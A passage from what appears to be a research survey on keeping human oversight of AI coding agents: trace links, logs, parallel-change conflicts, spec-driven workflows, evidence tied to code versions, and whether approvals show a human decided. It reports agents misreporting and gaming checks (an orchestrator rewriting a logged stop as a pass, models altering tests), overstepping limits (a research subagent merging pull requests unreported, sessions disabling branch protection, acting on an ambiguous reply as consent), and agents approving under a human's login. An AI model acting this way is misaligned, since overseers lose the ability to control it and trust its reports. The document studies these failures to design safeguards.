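The main objection to automatic links is that if the same model writes the code, the tests and the links, one misunderstanding can affect all three. Suppose a brake controller must respond within 120 milliseconds of the pedal signal, but an agent assumes that the time starts after the signal has been filtered. It writes software that takes 30 milliseconds to filter and 110 for the rest, and a test that starts timing after the filter. The test passes and the link connects it to the right requirement, so coverage is complete even though the brakes respond 140 milliseconds after the pedal signal.

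None of these experiments measures how often this happens, but Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-5 criticise and revise its own links. Compared with a single pass using the broad prompt, this produced about half as many false links, but also 148 fewer correct ones. A model can therefore catch many of its own mistakes, at least when tracing existing systems. A misreading that also shaped the code and the test is probably harder to find because, as Ghanem explains, writers and checkers can struggle with the same situations.

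Asking the model to explain its links helps, but only to a limited extent. In DRILS, average precision fell from 76.3% to 63.5% when the judging model no longer saw the reasons behind the proposed links. Good reasons evidently help the judging model reject bad links, but relying on them might also lead it to accept a wrong link that is well argued, a possibility Etezadi and colleagues did not test.

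Traceability links do not ensure that the code is correct. *TraceDev* maintains a graph of links while its agents write the software, and uses it to find and repair missing or incorrect implementations. Its success rate, which measures whether the code works as specified, was still only 54% on one dataset and 57% on the other.

A better safeguard is a check that doesn't depend on how the model read the requirement. A tool can confirm the link between a test and the code by running the test and recording which functions it calls. An engineer can also slow the software until it responds in 145 milliseconds and see whether the test fails. The agent's test would still pass, exposing the mistake. For safety requirements, a person should also compare the wording with what the test measures. Models are useful for suggesting links, but someone should check each suggestion before relying on it.

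### Logs that are too long to read

The other objection is that nobody will read a complete record. The 45 real coding-agent sessions in *Soei* produced 102,233 log records, an average of more than 2,200 each. Reading an average session's log at five seconds per record would take over three hours. Long logs also create a security risk, since 1,326 of the records contained text that looked like passwords or access keys.

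This is a serious objection if engineers are supposed to read logs as part of routine review. It matters less for an investigation, where an engineer usually needs only the part about one function. If each artefact links to the part of the log that records how it was produced, as in Bosch's system, she can go straight there. Connections between sessions have to be based on content rather than timing, because sessions often build on much older work. In *Soei*'s data, the median gap before one session reused another's work was 8.8 days. A rule that connected sessions less than ten minutes apart found only 6 of 24 linked pairs.

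*Soei* keeps a shorter ledger, about a fifth the size of the raw logs, that omits file contents and credentials but still shows whether a check followed the last edit. *Soei* estimates that no check followed it in 23.4% of the episodes in which agents edited code. But a ledger without content doesn't show why an agent allowed the filter 30 milliseconds. A summary might, though Albu and colleagues object that summaries leave out the options people considered and the reasons for their choice. They leave the comparison of summaries with full conversations to future research. Until then, a team could use a short ledger for routine review and keep the full logs for investigations, with the secrets removed and access restricted.

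## How do requirements, code and tests stay consistent when agents change them in parallel?

Trace links show which artefacts are related, but not whether they are consistent. The more agents work on a product at once, the more often one of them changes something that another relies on.

Consistency can mean three things. Artefacts are consistent if the requirement, design, code and tests describe the same behaviour. In the brake controller, all of them should use the new limit of 120 milliseconds. Parallel changes are consistent if they still work when combined. Evidence is consistent with a version if it comes from that version. A test report from Monday can be accurate and still not apply to code that an agent changed on Tuesday.

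### Two good changes that fail together

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example that fits the online shop. The shop keeps its prices in a database. One agent adds a cache so that the shop can look up a price again without querying the database. The agent also changes the function that updates a price, so that each update removes the old price from the cache. Meanwhile, a second agent, working from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database.

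Suppose one agent adds a price cache to a shop's software while a second agent adds a function that updates prices in bulk. Each change passes its tests, and the two merge without a conflict. Then a customer looks up an item that costs $100, which puts the price in the cache. The shop cuts the price to $80 with the bulk function, but the next customer still sees $100. The cache only works if every price update clears the old price, and the second agent has no way of knowing that.

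*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict. In a textual conflict, two changes affect the same lines or files, and version control cannot automatically merge them. In a build conflict, the changes merge but the result does not compile, for example because one agent added a required input to a function and another agent's code still calls it without that input. The pricing fault is a semantic conflict, in which the code merges and runs but behaves wrongly.

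Of 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same project. Xu and colleagues tried merging 716 such pairs. Textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products, though mixed pairs were rare. In about 42% of the conflicted files, either one agent had deleted the file and the other had changed it, or both had created it with different contents. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that larger pull requests were more likely to conflict.

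Textual conflicts take time to resolve but are easy to notice. Semantic conflicts are more dangerous, and nobody knows how common they are. Xia and colleagues had a model redo pairs of changes that people had already merged into Django, a widely used web framework. Combining the model's versions caused a new failure in one of 834 runs. They then designed tasks so that one change altered a function the other needed, and 97% of 108 runs failed. Neither figure gives the rate for agents' unreviewed work, because the Django pairs had probably become compatible during development and review, and the designed tasks were meant to conflict.

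### Separate copies for each agent

A team can keep agents from overwriting each other's files by giving each one a worktree, a separate folder with its own files and branch but the same version history. Anthropic's Claude Code can do this for every session and subagent. While an agent works in a worktree, the program blocks its editing tools from changing the main copy. But the program doesn't track which files a shell command writes, so a copy command can still change the main copy unless a permission rule or a sandbox prevents it. Worktrees also share permissions, so an engineer who clicks "don't ask again" for a command in one worktree normally allows it in all the others.

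Separate copies also prevent agents from seeing each other's work, which is how the pricing fault arose. Anthropic's *parallel sessions and subagents* advises engineers to split the work into tasks that touch different files, and to run tasks that share files one after another. This prevents most textual conflicts, but it might not have prevented the pricing fault, because the cache and the bulk function could easily be in different files. In an experiment in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, one subagent called another's module with an argument that the module did not accept. The call made 34 tests fail until a third subagent fixed the module.

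Telling agents about each other's changes can help. In the tasks that Xia and colleagues built, a short message about the other change rescued 82% of the runs. However, they generated the message from a finished change, so it was complete and correct. An agent halfway through its work could share only a plan or a draft.

Another approach is to declare changes in advance. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) used a planning model to list the parts of the code that each of two agents would change, and a program made one agent wait if the lists overlapped. Both agents' features worked in the combined code in 50.0% of 90 runs, compared with 23.3% without coordination. But the program made an agent wait in 96.7% of the runs, including most of those in which the changes would not have clashed. Always running the two agents one after the other also gave 50.0% and, by Nikolaev's estimate, took slightly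 less time.

Nikolaev also tried a looser version that reserved less code at the start. It stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried to change something outside the plan, and success fell to 22.2%. In 45 of those 46 runs, the plan had included the right file but not the right part of it. The planner could predict roughly where an agent would work, but not precisely enough to separate two agents' work safely. The coding model was small, so stronger models may do better.

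### Merge queues

GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes how a merge queue tests each change together with the changes ahead of it. Suppose the cache is first in the queue and the bulk update second. The queue makes a temporary branch from the latest shared code plus the cache, and runs the required tests on it. It also makes and tests a second branch that adds the bulk update. If both branches pass, the queue merges both changes. If the cache fails, the queue removes it and tests the bulk update again without it.

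The queue solves a common problem with evidence because its test results describe the combined code, not each change alone. The pricing fault would still get through unless a test looks up a price, changes it with the bulk function and looks it up again. Neither agent had a reason to write that test, because one had no information about the bulk function and the other had none about the cache. The queue also repeats only the automatic checks, so an engineer who approved the bulk update before the cache existed does not review it again.

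The merge queue can also fail. On April 23, 2026, a fault in GitHub's merge queue caused some merges to undo previously merged changes. The fault lasted about four and a half hours, according to GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. The older versions were still in the history, but GitHub could not safely repair every project automatically. A team that had reviewed and tested a change could find it missing from the shared code, so it is worth comparing what a queue merged with what it tested.

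Agents are not yet good at managing a queue of pull requests on their own. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026) asked six models to work out how a set of pull requests affected each other, choose as many as could safely be merged, and put them in a workable order. Only 8 of 324 runs got everything right.

### Shared instructions that go out of date

Instruction files, or rules files, give every agent the same conventions. A line such as "every price update must clear the cache" would have prevented the pricing fault if someone had added it before the second agent started.

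Instruction files for coding agents are easy to forget when the code changes. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

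Xu and Wu blame the way agents receive the two sources. The model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less weight so that hostile text in a web page or file can't take control of the agent. Adding one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to prioritize existing code and report every inconsistency, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

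In every conflict in these projects, the file was out of date. But if a team had just adopted a new convention and updated the file first, agents following the same instruction would keep using the old convention. Asking agents to report conflicts is probably the more useful half of the instruction, because it lets a person decide. When asked to, both agents reported the conflicts in all 160 runs.

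### Starting from a written specification

In specification-driven development, engineers and agents first write down what the software should do, and agents then plan, write and test the code from that specification. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that if agents can regenerate the code at any time, the specification is the lasting product, and reviewers should examine it instead of every line of code.

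A full, shared specification seems to help parallel agents, and a report of their conflicts seems to be of little use without it. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents wrote parts of the same program, but one stored its data as lists and the other as dictionaries, which look up entries by name. When an agent merged the two versions using the full specification, the merged program passed 30 of 31 tests. When the agent had a report of the conflicts but not the full specification, the program passed only 2.

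*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), the best field study so far, draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, discussions on Reddit and an analysis of 266 active public projects. Most practitioners found that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit reported that the approach took about twice as long as direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. After months of use, the team could not prove that its code was better.

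Agarwal and colleagues distinguish implementation drift, where the code departs from the specification, from spec decay, where the specification goes out of date. Suppose the specification sets a login session to expire after 30 minutes. If an agent implements 60, that is implementation drift. If the team later decides on 60 and changes only the code, that is spec decay. In both cases a check can report that the numbers differ, but a person has to decide which one is right.

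Specifications probably decay more when they contain too much detail. Agarwal and colleagues found that 77.6% of the specifications they examined described how to build the software as well as what it should do. Many named particular functions or files, which can change even when the behaviour stays the same.

A new specification can also be wrong about the existing code. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), an agent wrote a specification for a large change, then checked it against the code in 14 rounds and made about 85 corrections. Its count of affected files rose from 110 to 160, so an engineer who approved the first draft would have missed nearly a third of them.

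### Two ways to keep people in the process

Martin and Schwander (2026) developed AI-SDLC, a process for specification-driven work, for a course at the Swiss university FHNW and describe it in *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education*. Its six phases are Bootstrap (setting up the project), Specify, Design, Develop, Validate and Deploy. Once a phase has begun, the agent can carry out all of it without asking for approval of each action. People keep control by inspecting and correcting the artefacts that connect the phases.

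An agent might write a specification for the order limit that wrongly counts cancelled orders. The engineer can correct it before the agent uses it to design the change, but if she misses the mistake, it carries over into the design, the tests and the code.

Of the 34 students on the course, 13 completed Martin and Schwander's questionnaire. All 13 agreed that the Specify phase made them sharpen the requirements before the agent started coding. But 11 described a time when they accepted code without fully understanding it, and Specify was among the phases that students most often cut short. One student also described a problem with parallel work: when a developer agrees on a change with an agent, the change is not passed on to the other developers' agents. Someone has to record the decision in a shared artefact, because AI-SDLC does not do this automatically. The students were mostly inexperienced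 programmers, so professionals might use the process differently.

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a workflow for Claude Code that moves from a decision record to a specification, a plan, a task list, execution and archiving. The user must approve each artefact in words before the next stage starts. A reviewing agent also checks each artefact against a fixed list of typical defects.

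During execution, an orchestrator gives each task to a new agent, with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project folder with its state at the start of the round. If it finds a change not declared in any task, it is supposed to stop.

AI-SDLC lets people correct an artefact, while the gated workflow requires them to make a decision. However, nearly all the controls in the gated workflow are instructions that the model carries out itself, whereas ordinary code enforces the phase gates in Madatha's control plane.

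### An audit of the gated workflow

Abdo and Brom examined the records of all nine features they built with the final version of their workflow, in seven projects, between September and the end of October 2026. Five of the nine were books, a research dossier and the paper itself, rather than software. The agents completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks, and five of the nine features were finished.

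The agents that carried out the tasks mostly kept to their files. Only one left an undeclared change in the project folder, and the check caught it. The orchestrator was less reliable. It flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped because of them only four times. Most of the 11 were harmless: six came from software syncing the folder with cloud storage, and three from work the authors had requested or authorised during a round. But the orchestrator also recorded other undeclared changes as acceptable. Once it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to rewrite the result as a pass. This failed only because the script edited the wrong row.

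For 15 of 20 artefacts, the reviewing agent's first review reported at least one blocking problem, which had to be fixed before work could go on. Common examples were technical claims without proof, vague success criteria and tests that nobody could run as written. These seem worth fixing before an agent writes any code. But Abdo and Brom did not check how many findings were real defects or how many defects the reviewer missed. The reviewer may have reported too many faults, since only 5 of its 111 reports listed none, although its instructions described this as the expected result most of the time. It was also less independent than planned, because 39 of 81 recorded prompts included the orchestrator's own account of the work.

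It is harder to tell what the human gates contributed, since Abdo and Brom do not count how often they rejected or changed an artefact at a gate. In one case, a gate failed when the orchestrator asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, took an ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent correctly objected that nobody had approved the tasks, but it could not stop the work. The orchestrator edited the tasks and started them within two minutes without asking again. Abdo and Brom noticed only after the figures had been replaced, and had the change reversed.

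The audit has no comparison group, so it cannot show that the controls prevented anything. Abdo and Brom also designed the workflow, were its only users and had Claude Code analyse the records. The audit offers little evidence about parallel work in particular, because all but one feature ran with parallel execution switched off. Even so, one of the authors edited a chapter online while an agent was working on it, and the conflict nearly went unnoticed. A task had declared that chapter, so the check treated the change as expected.

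Abdo and Brom suggest that software outside the model should run the checks and impose the stops. They have not tested this, but the attempt to rewrite a stop is a good argument for it.

### Drifting specifications and altered tests

A specification can drift from the code without any warning. According to *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), this usually happens when developers change the code and put off updating the specification, the tests still pass, and the next agent works from the old text. In *Codified Context* (2026), an outdated specification for combat led an agent to base damage calculations on data fields that the project had already replaced. The project now has a program that warns agents at the start of a session if code has changed without a matching update to its specification.

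*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a program that blocks a change when the code and specification disagree. On every commit, the program checks, without using an AI model, whether each file belongs to part of the specification, whether the code uses only declared dependencies, and whether each finished part has the required test evidence. A program like this can detect an undeclared dependency, but it would miss the difference between a 30-minute and a 60-minute session unless a test covered it.

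Agents sometimes need to edit tests, because some changes require new ones. When the brake controller's limit fell from 150 to 120 milliseconds, three tests had to change. But an agent allowed to make that edit could also raise the limit in those tests to 200 so that slow software passes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this test-oracle tampering, which includes altering expected results and marking tests to be skipped.

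*Truthgate* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, in which leading models often passed tasks that had no legitimate solution, in part by modifying the tests. This doesn't show how often agents tamper with tests in normal work, where most tasks can be solved honestly. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that pull requests made with agents more often add new tests, while those made by people more often modify or delete existing ones. That is somewhat reassuring, although changing a single number can be enough to defeat a test.

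Leaving tests unchanged can also be a mistake. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,387 pull requests by agents that changed code under test, and about half changed no tests. This is fine if the agent only restructured the code, but if the required behaviour changed, the old tests may still pass, as they did when the brake controller took 140 milliseconds.

A simple precaution is to run both the original tests and the agent's version of them on the new code. If an original test fails, someone has to say which requirement changed. The workbench should also show changed expected results separately, so that an engineer doesn't have to find a value such as "200" among hundreds of changed lines.

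### Evidence from an older version

Even when the requirement, code and tests are all in order, the test result can come from the wrong version. Suppose version 41 of the brake controller responds in 118 milliseconds and passes its test. An agent then merges a new filter for the pedal signal, and version 42 takes 126 milliseconds, but the workbench still shows the pass from version 41.

Koch proposes the Agile-V Assurance Spine, a set of rules for deciding whether evidence justifies a step such as a merge or a release. Before verification starts, the team freezes a baseline of requirements, acceptance criteria, risks, policy and the kinds of evidence needed. Agents can suggest changes for the next cycle but cannot weaken the current criteria. For example, an agent could not make a 126-millisecond result pass by raising the limit to 130.

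Each item of evidence has to identify the exact version it describes by a digest, which is a hash of its content. It also lists the properties it is supposed to establish. Koch does not take this list at face value:

TrustedProps(*e*) = properties(*e*) ∩ Cap(source(*e*))

Here *e* is an item of evidence, and properties(*e*) is the item's own list of properties. Cap(source(*e*)) is the list of properties that this kind of source can establish, taken from a register outside the agents' control. The symbol ∩ keeps only the properties on both lists. For example, a unit test can never establish that a person approved something.

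Suppose that before releasing the brake controller, the team must show what its response time is, that this was measured on real hardware, and that a safety engineer approved the result. The table shows hypothetical evidence for version 41.

| Evidence | Properties it lists | What its source can establish | Trusted properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Response time, real hardware | Response time | Response time |
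| Test on a brake rig | Response time, real hardware | Response time, real hardware | Response time, real hardware |
| Engineer's signature | Human approval | Human approval | Human approval |

The trusted properties of the passing evidence must together cover everything the claim needs. The rig test and the signature do so here, but replacing the rig test with the simulation would leave a gap, because a simulation cannot show how real hardware behaves. In the strict version of the rules, the simulation report would not count at all, because it lists a property that its source cannot establish. No item for the same claim may report a failure or an error either, so a team can't run a test five times and keep only the one pass.

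None of this evidence counts for version 42, because the digests in it belong to version 41. The team has to run the tests again, and the rig now measures 126 milliseconds, which fails the test and blocks the release. The engineer's signature also lapses. This matters because people's approvals, like test results, can refer to superseded versions, as the next section describes at a fintech company.

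The team doesn't have to repeat everything after a change if it records what each piece of evidence depends on, such as the source code, the compiler or the hardware. A change then affects only the evidence that depends on what changed. An earlier approval of the requirement's wording, for example, would still be valid with the new filter. If the list of dependencies may be incomplete, the team has to repeat more. This is sensible, but it means the method saves less work when the team's trace links are less complete.

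Suppose another agent then fixes the filter, and version 43 passes every test and gets its approval. If somebody merges a change to the valve software five minutes later, the release will contain untested code. Koch's last-minute check would stop it, because the check compares the digest and the policy as well as the authorisation.

This strictness could become a problem with many agents. If they merge a change every ten minutes and the rig test takes two hours, the latest version will never have current evidence. The team would have to batch changes or stop merging before a release, losing some of the speed it gained from running agents in parallel.

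The Assurance Spine is one author's design and has no results from production. Koch's published code shows that the rules work in prepared scenarios, but it does not show that they reduce defects or are worth the delay. The rules also do not protect against a wrong requirement in the frozen baseline. Koch proposes a field study that would compare the method with ordinary testing and review on missed defects, delivery time and reviewers' effort. A team can adopt the simplest part without waiting for that study by rejecting any test result that does not come from the exact code it is about to release.

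## Can the records show that a person made the decision?

In Koch's scheme, an engineer's signature counts as evidence that a person approved a release. This works only if she alone can sign with it. An agent that works through her account can often sign too, and its approval then looks exactly like hers.

### Why a second person's approval counts

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. In an accounts department, the employee who orders goods should not also approve the payment. In software development, the author of a change should not be the only person who decides to merge it.

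The second person may catch an honest mistake and makes fraud harder. Suppose a developer at the online shop alters the refund code to send a few cents of every refund to a private account. If a colleague has to approve the change, the developer needs either an accomplice or a colleague who doesn't look closely. Both benefits depend on the colleague deciding independently.

For each approval, GitHub stores an account, a version of the code, a verdict and a time, but it cannot directly record whether a person made the decision. Companies could assume that the account's owner made it because each employee had a login and was not supposed to share it.

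Outside auditors rely on these records too. In a SOC 2 audit, an accountant examines how a service company protects its clients' data, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Under one of them, CC8.1, the company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. The criterion does not require a second person's review, but many changes are easiest to defend with one. If a company offers such reviews as evidence, the auditor can pick any change and ask who approved it, whether the tests ran first, and whether anything reached customers without review.

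### Agents with the technical lead's login

Bashi AI is a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' finances for credit funds. While the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, its technical lead, Manji, noticed that it could not fully answer the first of these questions. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports what Manji then found in twelve weeks of records.

Manji directed many Claude Code sessions at once. One session tracked the work and ran the merges. Another reviewed pull requests from the company's two other engineers and submitted approvals. Other sessions built features. Nearly all of this went through Manji's GitHub account, which also had permission to change the merge rules. The other engineers' agents used those engineers' accounts, and no agent had its own account.

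The company required every change to have approval from someone other than its author and to pass an automatic check before it could enter the main branch or production. GitHub enforced this through branch protection, a setting that blocks merges into chosen branches until stated conditions are met.

Between 21 July and 16 October 2026, the team merged 786 pull requests, and Manji associates 657 of them with agents. Of these, 229 had an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. The other 428 came from Manji's account without a marker, so their link to agents is inferred. The inference is probably sound, because session transcripts confirmed it for 330 of the 342 that Manji could check. The transcripts went back only to 14 September because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days.

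### Testing the gate from the records

Manji then tested whether each merge had met the rule. The rule required that someone other than the author approve the exact version merged and that the required check pass on that version, both before the merge. An approval did not count if GitHub had dismissed it or the reviewer had later changed the verdict. The test did not assume that branch protection had worked, so it could find merges that had bypassed it. It took about a thousand requests to GitHub to cover all 786 pull requests, so a company could easily run it every week.

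The results below leave out 63 routine updates to outside components by a bot.

| Period | Merges | Approved in time | Check passed in time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

In the setup period, administrators could merge without an approval and usually did. Another 22 merges had an approval only for an earlier version of the code. In the transition period, 14 of the 18 failures got their approval after the merge and four never got one. The six failures in the enforced period were all merges into working branches, which the rule did not cover.

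Branch protection also dealt well with outdated approvals. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because the code had changed afterwards. This affected 84 pull requests, a quarter of all those in that period, and in all but one, someone approved the final version before the merge. Some of these second approvals probably involved little thought, since 29 of the dismissals came only from bringing a branch up to date with the main one. One engineer described approving an otherwise unchanged pull request again as "close to zero effort".

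### The 71 approvals

All 263 merges into the main branch from 3 October met the rule. For 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried markers showing that an agent had helped write the code. These 57 appeared on GitHub as one colleague approving another's work.

Some of the approvals for these 71 changes relayed a decision that Manji had already made. Manji had left others to sessions instructed to review the code critically. Nobody recorded which were which, so Manji calls them "71 approvals whose decider cannot be established" rather than claiming that nobody made a decision.

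That reading is right, but it should not reassure an auditor much. The records would look the same whether Manji had carefully considered all 71 changes or none of them. The approvals also deter fraud less, because an engineer who knew that a session handled them would only have to get a change past a model, and could try as often as necessary.

The other 192 merges had an approval from one of the engineers' accounts. These approvals are not verified as human either, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. Manji's own sessions had opened 185 of these pull requests, so the engineers' approvals were the main human check on most of the company's new code.

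By mid-October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, where an auditor would probably look first. Manji expects an auditor to read the approvals as the technical lead's own and so proposes to disclose how they came about. No auditor has yet said whether disclosure would be enough.

### Agents that could change the rules

Manji's written instructions did not always hold. On 19 August, a subagent that was only supposed to do research and report back merged two pull requests. It also opened a new one to replace another. Its report did not mention this, and Manji discovered it through a routine query. After such mistakes, the team wrote standing corrections for later sessions to read. Of 45 corrections written between 21 September and 8 October, a technical mechanism fully enforced three and partly enforced seven. The other 35 were text only. (An AI model helped to classify them and no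 second person checked the result, so the exact split is uncertain.)

The agents could also switch off the gate, because Manji's account had permission to change branch protection. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session removed that extension, and nine pull requests were merged before the same session restored it. On 29 September, the required number of approvals dropped to zero for ten seconds, long enough for one merge. Agents made every change to branch protection that appears in the transcripts.

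Manji describes the unapproved merges of the transition period as deliberate exceptions, nearly all made under a recorded emergency procedure for security repairs. So there is little reason to think the agents were evading their instructions. But the login that was subject to the approval rule could also be used to suspend it, and doing so took an agent seconds.

The exceptions also removed a safeguard against ordinary errors. On 1 October, while enforcement was off, the team's merge program read the wrong status and logged four merges as having passed the required check. Three had failed it and the check had not started for the fourth, so branch protection would have blocked all four.

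Even an agent that breaks no rule can leave a misleading history. On 14 October, an agent session merged seven pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds, and GitHub lists all seven merges as Manji's. Six had outdated approvals, and their checks started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, then got a new approval and a passing check before it entered the main branch, as the team intended.

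### What the engineers reported

Manji also asked the two engineers what their approvals involved. One uses review agents, which read the change, run the tests and draft a review. The engineer checks the findings, reads the exact text that will go out and decides whether to post it. By this account, the approval records a person's decision, but that decision rests largely on an agent's reading of the change. Whether the engineer reads enough is a separate dispute. Neither engineer was confident that they knew whether a person or an agent had prepared a colleague's pull request, and they rated this knowledge at two and three on a five-point scale.

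Both said review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines, such as real data or extreme values. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own computer, although the automatic check had passed.

The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a related fault. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes without the fix. The engineer had clearly made a decision, but the record was wrong because GitHub treats an approval as unconditional even when the accompanying comment sets a condition. An engineer who wants something fixed before the merge should request changes instead.

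This evidence comes from one startup with three engineers, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and manages the two people who answered the questions. We therefore can't infer much about other companies from the 27% figure. But a company with the same arrangement would have the same gap in its records, however many merges it affected.

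### Who executes and who decides

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, reconstructed the history of 29,585 pull requests in public projects, mostly from the middle of 2025, involving five AI coding tools. With Cursor, Devin and GitHub's Copilot, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests, but almost all the merges came from people's accounts.

Automated accounts merged only 54 pull requests, or 0.24% of those merged. A person had completed a review of 33 of these before the merge, so the bot seems only to have carried out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. A person might have configured the project to merge anything that passed its tests, or an agent might have decided. The logs don't show which happened, so Chung and Hassan treat 21 as an upper limit on the number of merges that agents decided by themselves.

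Bashi AI's experience suggests that this limit could be too low. The method counts an account as human unless GitHub labels it a bot or its name contains a word such as "copilot" or "claude". Between 28 September and 16 October, agents directly triggered 262 merges through Manji's account, and the method would presumably have counted them all as human. The finding that people hold nearly all merge authority is therefore more reliable as a statement about accounts than about people.

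A log also cannot show how much thought went into a review. Chung and Hassan note that an approval after 30 seconds leaves the same entry as one after a thorough reading.

The signed record that Kainan and Hershman propose would fix part of this. It would link a commit to the agent sessions behind it, and each agent review would have its own record. The logs and the signing key would stay outside the agent's reach, and a missing record would block the merge. In one of their examples, an agent approves a minor change, and the record lists no human reviewer and gives a team's shared email address as the accountable owner. This is more accurate than recording an approval in the technical lead's name, but a shared address doesn't identify who would answer for a mistake.

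Kainan and Hershman note that a signature proves only that an authorised signer produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement could still be false or leave something out. In Bashi AI's case, such records would have shown that agents submitted the 71 approvals. They probably would not have shown who decided, since Manji could not work that out even with the sessions' transcripts.

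### Keeping agents and people apart

If each agent has its own account, the history at least shows which actions agents took. Manji points out that this is not enough on GitHub, where permission to open pull requests includes permission to review them. An agent with its own account could still approve a colleague's change, and the approval might count.

So the rule that counts approvals has to exclude agents. GitHub lets a project keep a list of code owners, the accounts responsible for particular files, and require an approval from one of them. If the list contains only people, agents can still review changes, but their approvals don't meet the requirement. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a newer rule that can require approvals from a named team, for example two from the security team for any change to the login code. This rule would have the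 same effect as long as no agent belongs to the team.

Neither rule helps if an agent can use a listed person's login. This is the step companies are most likely to get wrong, because an agent on an engineer's computer can often use whatever credentials she has saved there. A person's approval should require something the agent cannot operate, such as a confirmation on her phone or a physical security key she has to touch.

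The same reasoning applies to decision records, which state who decided what. Manji argues that a record the agent can write is not independent evidence. A note in the review text saying that the lead has agreed is only the agent's claim. The simplest good record is the person's own approval of the exact version, given through a login that no agent holds. The team should also write down what approval means. According to one engineer, approval at Bashi AI means that a person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, which is less than many auditors would assume.

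Reserving approvals for people takes time, but perhaps less than expected. The 71 merges fell within two weeks, so Manji would have had to decide on about five changes a day. Anthropic, by contrast, merges more than 30,000 changes a day, according to a company post that Manji cites. At that scale, having a person decide on every change would require a very large number of reviewers or very quick approvals. A company might do better to let agents approve low-risk changes under the agents' own names.

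Only people should be able to change the gate. This restriction would probably have made the biggest difference at Bashi AI, because all 17 unapproved or unchecked merges into protected branches during the transition period happened while the rules were suspended. Emergencies still need an exception, but a person can grant it from a separate administrator account and record the reason. An auditor can then distinguish approval after the fact from no approval at all.

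GitHub partly prevents agents from changing its settings for Copilot's reviews. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), an app with its own identity cannot change these settings for a whole organisation through GitHub's API. It can change them for a single repository if it has write permission for administration, so a team should not give an agent that permission. An agent using an administrator's login might get around both limits.

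Bashi AI had not tried most of these remedies when the paper appeared. Three days after the study ended, its agents were still using Manji's account. Manji plans to give them their own identity before the audit, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works or how much it slows the team.

### When the platform's own agent approves

GitHub has stricter rules for its own coding agent than Bashi AI had for its sessions. If an engineer asks Copilot to write a pull request, she can approve the result, but GitHub does not count her approval towards the required number, so someone else has to approve it. This is sensible because she set the task and is in effect a co-author. The rule works because Copilot has its own identity on GitHub, so GitHub can identify the changes it wrote.

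Copilot can also review pull requests. By default, GitHub treats its reviews as comments, which do not count as approvals. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot give approvals that count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option was still in public preview when GitHub announced it, and a project can restrict it to certain files. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. Since November, GitHub's data has identified Copilot's reviews, so an auditor can separate them from human ones.

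A few days before the approval option appeared, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including the Copilot cloud agent. One Copilot agent can therefore review another's work. Before turning on approvals, a team should test whether its settings would also let the reviewing agent give the approval that the other agent's pull request needs.

Anthropic now sells something similar. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* the November 2026 beta launch of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub. One part of it follows a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to particular files and where Claude may approve. The shop could require two people to approve changes to its billing code and one to approve changes to its test data.

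The number of people the policy requires is a weaker check than it looks. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* warns that the author can count as one of them, so a rule that requires one person may be met by the author alone. If the rule requires no one, a bot's pull request can merge without any person seeing it. Claude can also approve a change that has not been reviewed, because permission to approve does not by itself start a review. A team can prevent this by allowing Claude to approve only after its code review has passed.

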